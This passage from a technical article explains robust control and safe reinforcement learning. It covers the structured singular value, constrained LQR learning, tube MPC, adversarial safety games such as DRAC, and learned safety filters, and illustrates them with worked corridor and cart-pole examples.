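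In the last row, the controller adjusts the distillate (the flow of top product) instead of the reflux. Errors of 20 per cent then do little harm, because an error in the boilup no longer changes how much product leaves at each end. In this model, changing which flow the controller adjusts helps more than optimising the controller. The column is still uneven by a factor of about 71, so unevenness alone does not rule out joint robustness. The harm comes from errors that turn a large command in the weak direction into an unintended change in the strong one.

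### What the structured singular value measures

The table lists values of the *structured singular value*, written μ, which is central to Doyle's *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (1985). To calculate it, a designer collects all the model errors in a block Δ and everything else, including the controller, in a matrix M. The size of the smallest allowed Δ that makes the loop formed by M and Δ unstable is 1/μ, so a large μ means that a small error can destabilize the loop. "Structured" means that Δ contains only errors that could occur physically. For instance, an error in the reflux valve does not also move the boilup valve.

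To account for disturbances, the designer adds a fictitious error that feeds the output back to the point where the disturbance enters. If the loop amplifies disturbances too much, some fictitious error of the allowed size makes it unstable. The loop is therefore robust to both model error and disturbance exactly when it stays stable under the real and fictitious errors together, which the designer can check with μ.

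A designer who ignores the structure may reject a good controller. With distillate and boilup as the adjusted flows, the third value rises from just under 1 to about 4.1 if the analysis allows an error in one flow to affect the other. The location of the error also matters. For the controller with the value of 5.78, Skogestad and colleagues found only 0.96 when they moved the same relative error from the column's inputs to its outputs. They also calculated that independent errors of just 0.7 per cent in the model's four gains could make the column uncontrollable in theory, but this does not happen in a real column because the gains change together.

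Computing μ is hard in general, so engineers usually settle for an upper bound. Keivan, Havens and colleagues point out in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a simple version of this bound is exact for errors that can vary over time. If the controller can also measure the full state, finding the best controller becomes a convex problem, which standard software can solve when the model is known. The same bound may be too pessimistic for errors that stay fixed.

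### From robust control to policy optimisation

H∞ control (pronounced "H-infinity") limits the largest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency and in any direction. Reinforcement learning can solve this problem because the problem is equivalent to a game. The agent picks the input u to minimise a cost, and an adversary picks the disturbance w to maximise that cost minus a penalty of γ²|w|². A smaller γ penalises disturbances less, so the agent needs a more cautious policy.

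Cui, Başar and Jiang (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Look at Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, reach the same policy from a different objective. A risk-sensitive agent minimises the average of an exponential of its total cost, which gives very bad runs more weight than an ordinary average would. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, the best policy for this objective also keeps the amplification below γ. The loop therefore stays stable under any model error of size up to 1/γ that acts between the same output and input.

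Such a bound covers the first two tests but not the third. Suppose γ is 5 and the loop amplifies disturbances by at most 4. A model error of size 0.2 leaves the loop stable but can raise the amplification to 4/(1 − 4 × 0.2) = 20. A designer who wants the guarantee to hold when the model is wrong has to include that requirement in the design explicitly, for example by using μ.

Cui and colleagues' learning algorithm has two loops. The inner loop finds the worst disturbance for the current policy, and the outer loop improves the policy against that disturbance. They prove that the exact algorithm converges to the best policy, and that with small errors in the updates it still ends up close to that policy. The agent can learn from recorded data without knowing the system's matrices, but it has to start with a policy that already meets the bound.

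Ordinary policy search can also work, even though the H∞ objective has no gradient at some points. *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (2022) proves that such a search reaches the global optimum if the agent observes the full state.

For joint robustness, Keivan, Havens and colleagues combine adversarial reinforcement learning with an older method called DK-iteration. Their method alternates between improving the policy for a fixed weighting of the signals through which the model error acts and improving the weighting for a fixed policy. It needs no equations, but it needs a special simulator. An ordinary simulator of the nominal model accepts outside disturbances, while theirs must also accept signals where model error would act and record the signals that would drive that error. The trainer therefore has to decide before training starts where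 the model might be wrong, which is not required when training only against random or adversarial pushes.

If the agent sees only some measurements, no convex version of the problem exists. In *Model-Free μ-Synthesis*, Keivan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested two search methods that use only estimated costs from a simulator. Both consistently matched conventional designs that use the model, and in some cases beat DK-iteration. In theory, the search is guaranteed only to converge, under certain assumptions, to a point where no small change brings an immediate improvement, which need not be the best policy.

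### Nonlinear systems and hard limits

The exact condition assumes that S + T = 1 and that the system responds to each frequency separately. Nonlinear systems in general have neither property. A designer can approximate a nonlinear system by a linear one and count the difference as model error. Skogestad and colleagues do this for the column, which is strongly nonlinear, but they warn that this is not rigorous. The linear approximation of gravity's pull on a pole is off by less than 1 per cent within 12 degrees of upright, but it is useless if the agent has to swing the pole up from below.

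Hard limits on the state are a problem even in linear systems, because H∞ control bounds the total energy of the output, while stepwise safety depends on its peak. Suppose a push of size 1 moves the state by 1 in the first step, 1 in the second, −1 in the third, and 0 after that. The H∞ norm, which is the largest amplification at any frequency, is √5, or about 2.24. But an adversary who pushes with −1 and then twice with +1 moves the state to 3, so a designer who treated the H∞ norm as a limit on the state would leave too little margin. With Gaussian noise, as in the risk-sensitive problem, no margin is large enough, because the noise is unbounded and will eventually carry the state past any fixed limit.

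## Learning a linear system without leaving its safe region

H∞ control cannot enforce hard limits on the state, but if no single disturbance exceeds a known size, a designer can calculate the worst peak directly. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, do this for a system whose model the agent still has to learn. The system is

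xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where the state x, the input u and the disturbance w are lists of numbers and A and B are matrices. The agent does not know A and B. It starts with rough estimates, Â and B̂, and with bounds ε_A and ε_B on their errors. No entry of w ever exceeds d. The state and the input must stay within fixed limits at every step, whatever disturbances occur within that bound.

Within these limits, the agent minimises a long-run average cost that depends on the squares of the state and the input. This problem is the *constrained linear quadratic regulator*, which adds limits to the *linear quadratic regulator*, a textbook problem in control. The cost is averaged over random disturbances, but the limits must hold in the worst case. Dean and colleagues note that the agent could not guarantee any safety without some initial knowledge of the system.

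### Designing the response instead of the controller

A designer could look for a matrix K and apply u = Kx. An early disturbance then affects the current state through a high power of A + BK, so simple limits on the state become complicated, non-convex conditions on K. *System level synthesis* avoids this by choosing the closed-loop response first and working out the controller afterwards. Let Φ(j) describe how a disturbance changes the state j steps later, and Ψ(j) how it changes the input. Then

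xₜ = Φ(1)wₜ₋₁ + Φ(2)wₜ₋₂ + …

uₜ = Ψ(1)wₜ₋₁ + Ψ(2)wₜ₋₂ + …

with the starting state counted as the earliest disturbance. Some linear controller achieves these responses if they obey the physics, which means that Φ(1) is the identity matrix and

Φ(j + 1) = AΦ(j) + BΨ(j)

These conditions are linear in Φ and Ψ. The state is too, so its worst case is easy to calculate. In the worst case, every entry of every past disturbance is +d or −d, whichever pushes the state further towards the limit. Each state coordinate can therefore reach at most d times the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of Φ(1), Φ(2) and so on. ‖Φ‖ denotes the largest such sum, and ‖Ψ‖ denotes the same quantity for the input.

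In the drone's corridor, with a correct model and a disturbance bound of 0.5, the policy u = −x removes each gust after one step. Its response is 1, 0, 0, …, so ‖Φ‖ is 1 and the drone stays within 0.5 of the middle. The gentler policy u = −x/2 has the response 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, which sums to 2, so gusts can push the drone to the wall. However, the gentler policy needs a third as much squared input on average. A designer can use a solver to find the response that needs the least squared input on average while keeping the worst case within the limits.

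### Model error as a disturbance that depends on the response

Now suppose the designer uses the estimates Â and B̂ to choose Φ and Ψ. At each step, the real system departs from the prediction by (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u. This departure acts like an extra disturbance, and it passes through the same response as a gust. It therefore moves the state and the input, which causes further departures. If a disturbance of size 1 leads to extra disturbances of size at most τ, these lead to others of size at most τ², and so on. The total is

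1 + τ + τ² + … = 1/(1 − τ)

as long as τ is below 1. A safe value for τ is ε_A‖Φ‖ + ε_B‖Ψ‖, so a response that dies out quickly with little input also reduces the effect of model error.

The designer then tightens the limits, which means requiring the predicted state to stay far enough inside them to leave room for both threats. For a system that starts at zero, the requirement in one dimension is

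‖Φ‖ × d/(1 − τ) ≤ distance to the wall

With an error bound of 0.3 and a disturbance bound of 0.5, the policy u = −x gives τ = 0.3 and a greatest distance of 0.714, which matches the direct calculation for the corridor. For the gentler policy, τ is 0.6 and the greatest distance is 2.5. The model error multiplies the greatest distance by 1.4 for the first policy and by 2.5 for the second.

Dean and colleagues state that any controller that meets their tightened conditions stabilises the real system and keeps it within its limits. Their proof works if the condition uses the sum of ε_A‖Φ‖ and ε_B‖Ψ‖, but the printed version uses the larger of the two, which is not enough when A and B are both uncertain. Suppose both errors in the corridor can reach 0.3 and the disturbance bound is still 0.5. Under the printed condition, the policy u = −x has τ = 0.3 and passes. But if the true values are A =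 1.3 and B = 0.7, the next position is 0.6x + w, and gusts can drive the drone to 1.25, past the wall. With the sum, τ = 0.6 and the predicted maximum is exactly 1.25, so the policy fails.

The method can also be too cautious when the system starts far from zero. It treats the starting state as a disturbance and uses the larger of that state's size and d in the model-error term at every later step. For example, suppose a drone starts at the wall, with an error bound of 0.5 and a disturbance bound of 0.1. The policy u = −x brings the drone within 0.6 of the middle in one step, but the method bounds this distance at 1.1, so it finds no safe controller.

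To make the problem finite, the designer optimises only the first L steps of the response and treats the rest as additional model error. When τ and a similar number that limits the rise in average cost are fixed, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which is convex. The designer solves it for different values of these two numbers and keeps the solution with the lowest cost. If the solver finds a solution, the starting state belongs to a robust invariant set, which the designer does not have to compute separately.

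### Why learning uses up the safety margin

A well-behaved controller can hide the system from the agent. Suppose the drone's next position is ax + bu + w and the agent always applies u = −x. With a = b = 1, the next position is w. With a = b = 1.5, it is also w, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. The agent has to vary its input in a way that the state does not determine. Dean and colleagues therefore add *excitation*, a random input η of size at most s:

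u = (the safe controller's input) + η

The safe controller must tolerate the excitation η as part of the disturbance. The design therefore raises the disturbance bound from d to d + s‖B‖, where ‖B‖ is the most that an input of size 1 can move any entry of the state. ‖B‖ is unknown, but the agent can use ‖B̂‖ + ε_B instead. The input limits must also leave room for η.

Excitation therefore uses up the same margin as model error and disturbance, so the agent has less room to experiment while it still has much to learn. In a corridor where a and b may each be wrong by up to 0.15 and the disturbance bound is 0.5, the policy u = −x leaves room for an excitation of at most 0.17. If the agent has reduced both errors to 0.05, the limit rises to 0.38.

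The theorem on learning concerns the least-squares estimate, which picks the matrices that best fit the recorded states and inputs. For n state variables, m inputs and a run of T steps, Dean and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the error in A and B is at most of the order of

(d/s) × C × √((n + m)/T)

apart from a logarithmic factor. The run must exceed a minimum length, and C reflects how strongly the controller's input reacts to disturbances. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, and so does halving the excitation at the same accuracy. In the corridor example, raising the excitation from 0.17 to 0.38 cuts the data needed to about a fifth.

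The safety and learning guarantees rest on different assumptions. During learning, the system stays within its limits for every sequence of disturbances up to size d, provided that the initial error bounds are correct. The error estimate requires the disturbances to be random, independent over time and zero on average. A steady wind would not endanger the drone during learning, but it could bias the estimate and so undermine the controller that the agent designs from it. An opponent who chooses the disturbances could do this deliberately. The formula also contains properties of the true system, which the agent does not know, so the agent cannot use it to calculate its new error bounds. Dean and colleagues suggest statistical methods such as bootstrapping, which re-estimates the model on resampled data, but these do not give certainty. After learning, the system is guaranteed to stay within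 its limits only if the new bounds are correct.

### The experiment and the cost of caution

Dean and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a double integrator, a simple model in which the input sets an object's acceleration. The position and velocity both had to stay between −8 and 8, and the input between −4 and 4. The bounds on the disturbance and on the initial errors in A and B were all 0.1. The agent used an excitation of up to 0.5 and a response of 15 steps. From distant starting points, a separate 20-step controller first brought the state closer to zero.

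The simulated runs stayed within the limits while the agent learned, and over 400 trials the estimation errors fell with time. When the researchers reduced the error bound to 0.001 and switched off the excitation, the controller could start from states closer to the limits. They also calculated the largest excitation that still allowed a safe design. This maximum rose as they widened the limits or reduced the model error. The main experiment used an excitation five times the disturbance bound, whereas the theorem assumes, for simplicity, that the excitation is no larger than that bound.

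The paper also bounds how far the learned controller's cost can exceed that of the best linear controller that knows A and B. Part of this extra cost shrinks in proportion to the model error. The rest comes from the tightened limits and disappears once the best controller satisfies them. If the best controller runs right up to a limit, some extra cost remains for any error above zero. In the experiment, the tightened problem used for the cost guarantee had no solution at errors of 0.05 or more, but at 0.03 or less the extra cost from the limits was close to zero. By the theorem's rate, reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.03 takes only about 2.8 times as much data.

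### Improving the controller during learning

This agent keeps its initial cautious controller until learning ends, whereas *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) improves the controller during a single run. The usual measure for such methods is *regret*, the total cost beyond that of the best linear controller that knows the system and respects the same limits. According to *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026), the best earlier regret for hard limits in several dimensions grew as T^(2/3) over T steps. Their method achieves √T, the best possible rate for the problem without limits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret over a million steps from 10,000 to 1,000.

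They get the faster rate with a weaker form of safety, in which each limit only has to hold with a stated probability at each step. This also lets them allow Gaussian noise. If that probability is 99 per cent, a run of 10,000 steps may break a limit 100 times on average. Their algorithm picks the policy that would be best if the model were as favourable as the data allow, then mixes it with a policy known to be safe until the result passes a cautious test. In 2025, Schiffer and Janson reached √T with hard limits, but only for one state variable and one input, and Hutchinson and colleagues consider it unclear whether that approach extends to more.

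### Keeping the state in a tube

In *model predictive control*, the controller uses a model to find the best sequence of inputs over the next N steps, applies only the first, and plans again from the new state. A plan that runs close to a limit is unsafe if the model is wrong or a disturbance such as a gust arrives. *Tube predictive control* therefore splits the state into a planned path and a deviation from it. A second controller pushes the state back towards the path, which keeps the deviation within a tube whose width the designer can calculate. The planned path must stay at least this width away from every limit, and it must end in a robust invariant set so that a safe plan still exists at the next step.

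If only disturbances are present, the designer can calculate the tube in advance. Model error complicates this because its effect depends on the path and the inputs, which the controller has yet to choose. *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* (Sieber, Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) distinguishes two ways to handle model error. One adds it to the disturbance, using the largest effect it could have anywhere within the limits. The other uses separate sets of possible models and disturbances, and calculates the tube from both.

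A variant of the corridor example, using the author's own calculations, shows how much of the safe region can be lost by lumping model error and disturbance together. Suppose the drone's next position is (1.5 + δ)x + u + w, where x is its current position, u is the agent's shift of at most 0.6 in either direction, and w is a disturbance of at most 0.1 in size. The drone therefore drifts outwards on its own. The walls are at −1 and 1, and the model error δ can change at every step but is never larger than e in size. If the designer treats the model error and the disturbance separately, the agent can keep the drone between the walls from any starting distance from the centre up to 0.5/(0.5 + e). If the designer lumps them, the disturbance bound becomes 0.1 + e at every position, and the greatest starting distance is (0.5 − e)/0.5, provided that this is at least 0.1 + e.

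| Bound on model error | Greatest safe start, kept separate | Greatest safe start, lumped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | None |

Treating model error and disturbance separately enlarges the safe region by only 4 per cent when the error bound is 0.1, but by 56 per cent when it is 0.3. Lumping them together can also rule out every starting point in a wider corridor that is no more dangerous. This happens if the walls move out to −2 and 2 and the error bound is 0.2, because the lumped disturbance bound rises to 0.5. Dean and colleagues warn of this kind of behaviour, which their method avoids because its bound does not depend on the limits. In one dimension, the designer can recover the loss by planning as if the walls were at 0.71. This is harder with several state variables, because the effect of the error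 varies along the plan.

Two recent methods keep the set of possible models separate from the set of possible disturbances. In *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025), the matrices and the disturbance can each change at every step within their own set. The tube is a chain of regions, and the controller must be able to get from each region to the next for any matrices and disturbance in those sets. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) uses a region of fixed shape that the controller moves and resizes during operation. It also updates the set of possible models.

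Sieber and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their controller still represents model error and external disturbance with a single disturbance set, but it fits this set to the current plan while choosing the corrective feedback. They prove that if a safe plan exists at one step, another will exist at the next. The method is slow because the number of variables grows with the square of the planning horizon, so they split the work between a slow process that updates the tubes and a fast one that plans the path with tubes already in memory.

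### A tube that shrinks as the agent learns

In *Adaptive Tube MPC*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) let the tube shrink as the agent learns. They assume that A and B are fixed but unknown. After every step, the controller discards each pair of matrices that could explain the step only with a disturbance larger than the stated bound, just as the agent in the corridor discarded values of δ. If the bound is correct, this never discards the true model, so the method, unlike least-squares estimation, doesn't have to assume that the disturbances are random.

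The controller then lumps the remaining model error into the disturbance. It avoids some of the usual loss by calculating which states the system can reach at each future step, instead of allowing for every state within the limits. Learning reduces the loss further. In the table, cutting the error bound from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the lumped region from 0.40 to 0.80, close to the 0.83 that full separation would give. If the planner can't find a solution after an update, it uses a backup plan that does not depend on learning.

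Dey and Bhasin also aim to remove a common requirement of earlier tube methods, that a single linear feedback rule must stabilise every model in the set. This can be a serious restriction. Suppose the state doubles at every step without input, and the strength of the input lies between 0.5 and 2. Each such system is easy to stabilise if the agent knows the strength. But the rule u = kx stabilises the system with the weakest input only if k is between −6 and −2, and the system with the strongest only if k is between −1.5 and −0.5, so no single k works for both.

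Their design does not fully remove the restriction. It assumes that, for each estimate of the model, some feedback rule keeps the state inside a final region despite the largest lumped disturbance under the initial uncertainty. That disturbance covers the difference between the estimate and every other model in the set, so the same rule keeps the state in the region for every model, even with outside disturbances. Such a rule also stabilises every model, though perhaps not in the quadratic sense that earlier methods required. The design therefore still cannot handle the example with the doubling state, even though an agent could easily control that system if it could first measure the strength of its input.

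## One game in which disturbances attack both reward and safety

Tube methods need matrices that describe the system, or at least a set of candidate matrices. An agent that learns to drive a car or walk on two legs usually trains in a simulator, and its designer may have no such matrices. For this case, Li and colleagues propose training the agent against an opponent that controls the disturbance. They treat model mismatch and sensor noise as part of the disturbance, along with outside pushes.

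Li and colleagues see a gap between two kinds of earlier method. Safe reinforcement learning keeps the agent within safety limits but rarely accounts for an opponent. Robust reinforcement learning trains the agent against an opponent, but one that only tries to reduce the agent's reward.

### The rules of the game

A *zero-sum Markov game* is an MDP with a second player whose gain is the agent's loss. At each step the agent picks an action u, the adversary picks a disturbance w, and the next state follows from both:

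x′ = f(x, u, w)

The agent tries to maximize the total discounted reward, and the adversary tries to minimize it. Li and colleagues also require the safety margin h(x) to never be negative at any step, which makes this a *constrained zero-sum Markov game*. If there are several limits, h is the smallest of their margins, so it becomes negative as soon as the system breaks any of them.

The adversary can now attack both reward and safety, which may require different pushes. For example, a cart may have to carry its pole quickly to a target. The adversary can reduce the agent's reward just by holding the cart back, but to topple the pole it has to time its pushes to the way the pole is leaning.

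In this game, safety takes priority over reward. Inside the largest robust invariant set, the agent maximises its worst-case reward using only actions that are sure to keep it in the set. Outside the set, the adversary can force a safety violation, so the agent ignores reward and tries to minimise the violation.

### The safety value

The *safety value* of a run is the lowest value of h during that run. A policy's safety value in a state is the lowest safety value among all runs that the adversary can cause from that state. The optimal safety value V(x) of a state x is the highest safety value that any policy can guarantee from x. The largest robust invariant set therefore consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. Rewards add up over a run, but the safety value depends only on the worst moment, so an agent cannot make up for a violation by staying safe afterwards.

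In the drone's corridor, h(x) is 1 − |x|. If the designer combines a model error of up to 0.3 and a disturbance of up to 0.5 into a single disturbance of up to 0.8, the safest policy always steers for the middle line, but the disturbance can still push the drone 0.8 away from it, so V(x) is the smaller of 1 − |x| and 0.2.

The safety value obeys a recursive equation:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

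The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on. The order of max and min means the adversary picks w after seeing u.

This idea comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis*, which finds the safety value in continuous time by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the grid has 100 million points for the cart and pole, with four variables, and 10³⁴ for a simulated walker with 17. Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with a neural network trained on the states the agent visits.

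A companion paper, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), tested this on a problem with a known answer. An object moves along a line. The agent can accelerate it by up to 1 in either direction, and the disturbance can change that acceleration by up to 0.5. Position and velocity must both stay between −2 and 2. At speed v, the agent needs a distance of v²/2 to stop without a disturbance, but v² if the disturbance pushes against it all the way. If we ignore the small time step, the agent can stay safe from five-sixths of the states within the limits without a disturbance and from two-thirds with one. The sets of safe states that the network learned closely matched the exact ones.

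The recursive equation alone is not enough for learning, because it has false solutions. For example, V(x) = −5 everywhere satisfies it as long as h never falls below −5. Li and colleagues therefore mix in the present margin, using a discount factor γₕ just below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γₕ)h(x) + γₕ min{ h(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

This version has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. The solution approaches the true safety value as γₕ approaches 1, but for any γₕ below 1 it can be too optimistic. Suppose the margin h stays at 1 for ten steps and then drops to −0.1 for good. With γₕ = 0.99, the discounted value is slightly above zero, so the state counts as safe even though a violation is certain. With γₕ = 0.999, the value is negative for such a drop up to 95 steps ahead, so the state correctly counts as unsafe.

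### Two policies that improve together

To find the policy with the most reward, the agent needs to know the robust invariant set, and at the start it does not. *Dual policy iteration* therefore trains two policies side by side. The *safety policy* looks for the highest safety value, and the *task policy* looks for reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the safety value of the current safety policy against the worst disturbances.
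2. In every state, change the safety policy to the action with the highest worst-case safety value. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a chosen number of times.
3. Calculate the worst-case reward of the current task policy.
4. In every state inside the safety policy's robust invariant set, improve the task policy, using only actions whose worst-case safety value is at least zero. In every other state, copy the safety policy.

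In the corridor, the safety policy steers for the middle. The task policy may steer for any point within 0.2 of the middle, because the disturbance cannot carry the drone past a wall from there. If the drone earns more reward further to the right, the task policy steers for 0.2, the furthest point that is still safe, and the worst gust takes the drone exactly to the wall. If the designer kept the model error separate, a drone on the middle line could steer for any point within 0.5 of the middle.

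A designer could also finish the safety policy before starting on the task policy. Li and colleagues say this works well when a table can hold all the states. With neural networks, the safety values would be learned from states that the safety policy visits, so they may be wrong in states that the task policy prefers.

### What the proof covers

Li and colleagues prove that the safety value never falls from one round to the next. The safety policy's robust invariant set therefore never shrinks, and eventually becomes the largest possible. They also state that the task policy converges to the best worst-case reward inside that set.

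The proof assumes a finite number of states, actions and disturbances. It also assumes a deterministic system, in which the state, action and disturbance together fix the next state, so any randomness must be modeled as a choice by the adversary. Finally, it assumes that γₕ is close enough to 1. In a finite system, some value below 1 is always close enough, but the designer does not know that value in advance.

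The reward part of the 2023 version is flawed because the adversary in step 3 reacts to the action that the task policy has drawn at random, while the adversary in step 4 must commit before the draw. Suppose a state offers three actions. The first earns 1 against one disturbance and 0 against another, the second does the reverse, and the third earns 0.4 against both. In step 4, the policy chooses the first two actions with equal probability, because this earns 0.5 on average against an adversary that cannot see the draw. In step 3, the state is then valued at 0, because an adversary that can see the draw always picks the disturbance that earns nothing. One step earlier, the agent therefore takes an immediate reward of 0.3 instead of moving to this state. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving there was worth 0.45 if the adversary cannot see the draw, and 0.36 from the third action if it can,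 so the agent chose wrongly in either case.

Using the same order of moves in both steps fixes the method. The safety proof does not have this problem, because its adversary always moves second and neither side gains from randomness.

### DRAC, the version with neural networks

*Dually robust actor-critic* (DRAC) applies the scheme to continuous states and actions. In an actor-critic method, an actor network picks actions and a critic network estimates how well they will turn out. DRAC builds on soft actor-critic, which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. It trains eight networks: the task policy, the safety policy, an adversary for each, two critics for reward, one critic for safety, and a network that sets how heavily danger is penalized.

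DRAC uses two adversaries because searching for the worst disturbance in every state would take too long. The *performance adversary* learns to reduce the reward, and the *safety adversary* learns to reduce the safety value. At each step of data collection, DRAC picks one of them at random to supply the disturbance.

The price of danger replaces the ban on unsafe actions. With continuous states, the ban amounts to infinitely many constraints, one for each state. DRAC instead trains the task policy to maximise

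(expected reward) + λ(x) × (safety value)

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ(x) is the price in state x. Inside the current robust invariant set, the price rises where the task policy's safety value is negative and falls where it is positive. Outside the set, DRAC trains the price towards a fixed maximum, so that safety outweighs reward. This takes the place of copying the safety policy.

The convergence proof does not extend to DRAC, because its networks only approximate the values and it penalizes unsafe actions instead of banning them. Its safety adversary is also weaker than the one in the theory. The adversary observes the state but not the action, and it trains against the safety policy, although DRAC uses it to check the task policy. In the corridor, the safety policy steers for the middle, so gusts of +0.8 and −0.8 are equally harmful, and the adversary may learn to produce +0.8.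 If the task policy then steers for −0.9, the check predicts a next position of −0.1 and passes the action. A gust of −0.8 would take the drone to −1.7, far beyond the wall.

### The tests

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on three simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent has to push the cart quickly to a target while keeping the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. The disturbance is a horizontal force on the cart, up to half the agent's maximum. In RacingCar, a four-wheeled car has to follow the edge of a marked region quickly and accurately without crossing two boundaries, and the disturbance can reach a quarter of the agent's maximum. In Walker2D, a two-legged figure has to walk as far as possible with little effort while keeping its torso nearly upright and at a safe height. The disturbance pushes on the torso and both feet, but Li and colleagues don't report the range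 of the force.

The experiments compared DRAC with five other methods, all based on soft actor-critic. Each method was trained with five random seeds, and the policies were tested without disturbances, under DRAC's safety adversary and under DRAC's performance adversary.

| Method | Opponent in training | Calm conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for staying within the limits | None | Unsafe | Unsafe |
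| The same bonus, with an opponent | Attacks reward | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Lagrange multiplier | None | Safe | Unsafe |
| Invariant set learned without disturbances | None | Safe | Unsafe |
| SAC-RIS (DRAC without its performance adversary) | Attacks safety | Safe | Safe |
| DRAC | Attacks both | Safe | Safe |

Only DRAC and SAC-RIS, the algorithm from the companion paper, stayed safe in all three scenarios. SAC-RIS was safe even under the performance adversary, which was absent from its training. This fits the theory, because a policy that stays inside a robust invariant set is safe against every allowed disturbance, whatever the adversary's objective. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, so adding the performance adversary to training improved performance.

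When there were no disturbances, DRAC also obtained more reward than the two rival methods that remained safe. Those methods evidently failed to find the best policy for these conditions, which must obtain at least as much reward as DRAC's. Robustness itself cannot explain DRAC's advantage, because preparing for disturbances only restricts the agent.

The tests give only limited evidence of joint robustness, for two reasons. First, they vary only the disturbance, and the simulator's masses, lengths and friction are the same in testing as in training. Second, both attackers are DRAC's own networks. A different attacker might do more harm to any other policy, and also to DRAC's finished task policy, since the safety adversary trained against a different policy. A stronger test would train a new attacker against each finished policy. The journal version by Li, Hu, Wang and their co-authors,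 in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, lists the same three scenarios in its abstract.

The agent also broke its limits many times during training. Li and colleagues say in the companion paper that SAC-RIS therefore has to learn in a simulator rather than on a real system. This makes the untested question more pressing, because a policy trained in a simulator is always subject to some model error once it is deployed.

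### Safety filters built from the same game

A *safety filter* separates task performance from safety, which DRAC combines. Any task policy can propose an action, and the filter changes the action only if it is too dangerous. The designer can then replace the task policy without retraining for safety.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build such a filter from the safety value. They use a bounded disturbance to represent both unknown model error and outside pushes. The simplest filter waits until the proposed action could take the system out of the robust invariant set and then switches to the safety policy. Theirs intervenes earlier and more gently. Let Q(x, u, w) be the safety value when the agent starts with action u and the adversary with disturbance w. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that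 satisfies

min over w of Q(x, u, w) ≥ β × V(x)

where β lies between 0 and 1. (The paper allows more general functions of V(x).) With β = 0.9, the guaranteed margin can shrink by at most 10 per cent in one step. Oh and colleagues prove that, with the exact safety value, the filter always finds such an action and keeps the system inside the largest robust invariant set.

The filter learns the safety value by training the agent against an adversary, much as DRAC does, but its adversary can see the agent's action. An adversary trained against one policy may give a poor estimate of how safe other actions are, so Oh and colleagues train another adversary on actions from many policies, taken from several training runs. This addresses the weakness in DRAC that the corridor example showed. The new adversary is still only locally worst-case, so a very different disturbance could do more harm.

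In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot walked forwards while an adversary pushed on its torso with up to 50 newtons, at any point and in any direction. The simulation has 36 state variables. A trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent without a filter, 38 per cent with the filter that switches at the last moment, and 100 per cent with the new filter. Late switching left no room for errors in the learned safety value and made the robot jerk back and forth between the two policies.

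The attacker in this test was the network that the new filter uses in its own calculation, so the filter already accounted for its attacks. A second test, on an inverted pendulum, was fairer. For each of three filters, the researchers calculated the disturbance that would harm that filter most and ran 20 trials near the edge of the states it considered safe. No filter failed, not even one that was a rule of thumb with no valid guarantee in this setting, so passing the test is weak evidence of safety. The clearer result is that the learned filter classified almost all of the truly safe states as safe, while the other two classified far fewer.

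### Which model errors a disturbance can stand in for

Neither DRAC nor the walking robot was tested with a wrong model, but the theory gives a condition under which the game would protect them from model error. The condition is that, for any possible parameter value and gust, and any state in the robust invariant set and action the policy may take there, the adversary has an allowed disturbance that leads to the same next state. Everything that can happen in reality can then also happen in the game, so a policy that is safe in the game has joint robustness.

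The object on a line meets this condition easily. Suppose its motor delivers up to 30 per cent more or less than the agent commands, and wind adds an acceleration of up to 0.5. The agent never commands more than 1, so the motor's error never exceeds 0.3, and a disturbance bound of 0.8 covers both. Combining the two loses nothing here, because the agent has to brake with full force at the edge of the safe region, where the motor's error can reach 0.3.

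Whether a disturbance can have the same effect as an error in a parameter also depends on where the disturbance acts. In the equations of the cart and pole, the pole's angular acceleration depends on its lean, its length and the cart's acceleration. The masses of the pole and the cart affect it only by changing the cart's acceleration, so a force on the cart can exactly reproduce the effect of any error in them. For the 1 kg cart in the first section, a force of up to about 0.4 newtons, or 4 per cent of the agent's 10-newton push, has the same effect as increasing the pole's mass from 0.1 kg to 0.2 kg, if the pole is momentarily at rest and within 12 degrees of upright.

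A wrong pole length changes how the pole responds to the cart's acceleration, so no force on the cart can reproduce the resulting motion of both the cart and the pole. Nor can a force on the cart reproduce the effect of a gust that hits the pole. An adversary that pushes only the cart, as in DRAC's CartPole, therefore covers mass errors up to some size but offers no guarantee against a wrong pole length or wind on the pole, however hard it pushes.

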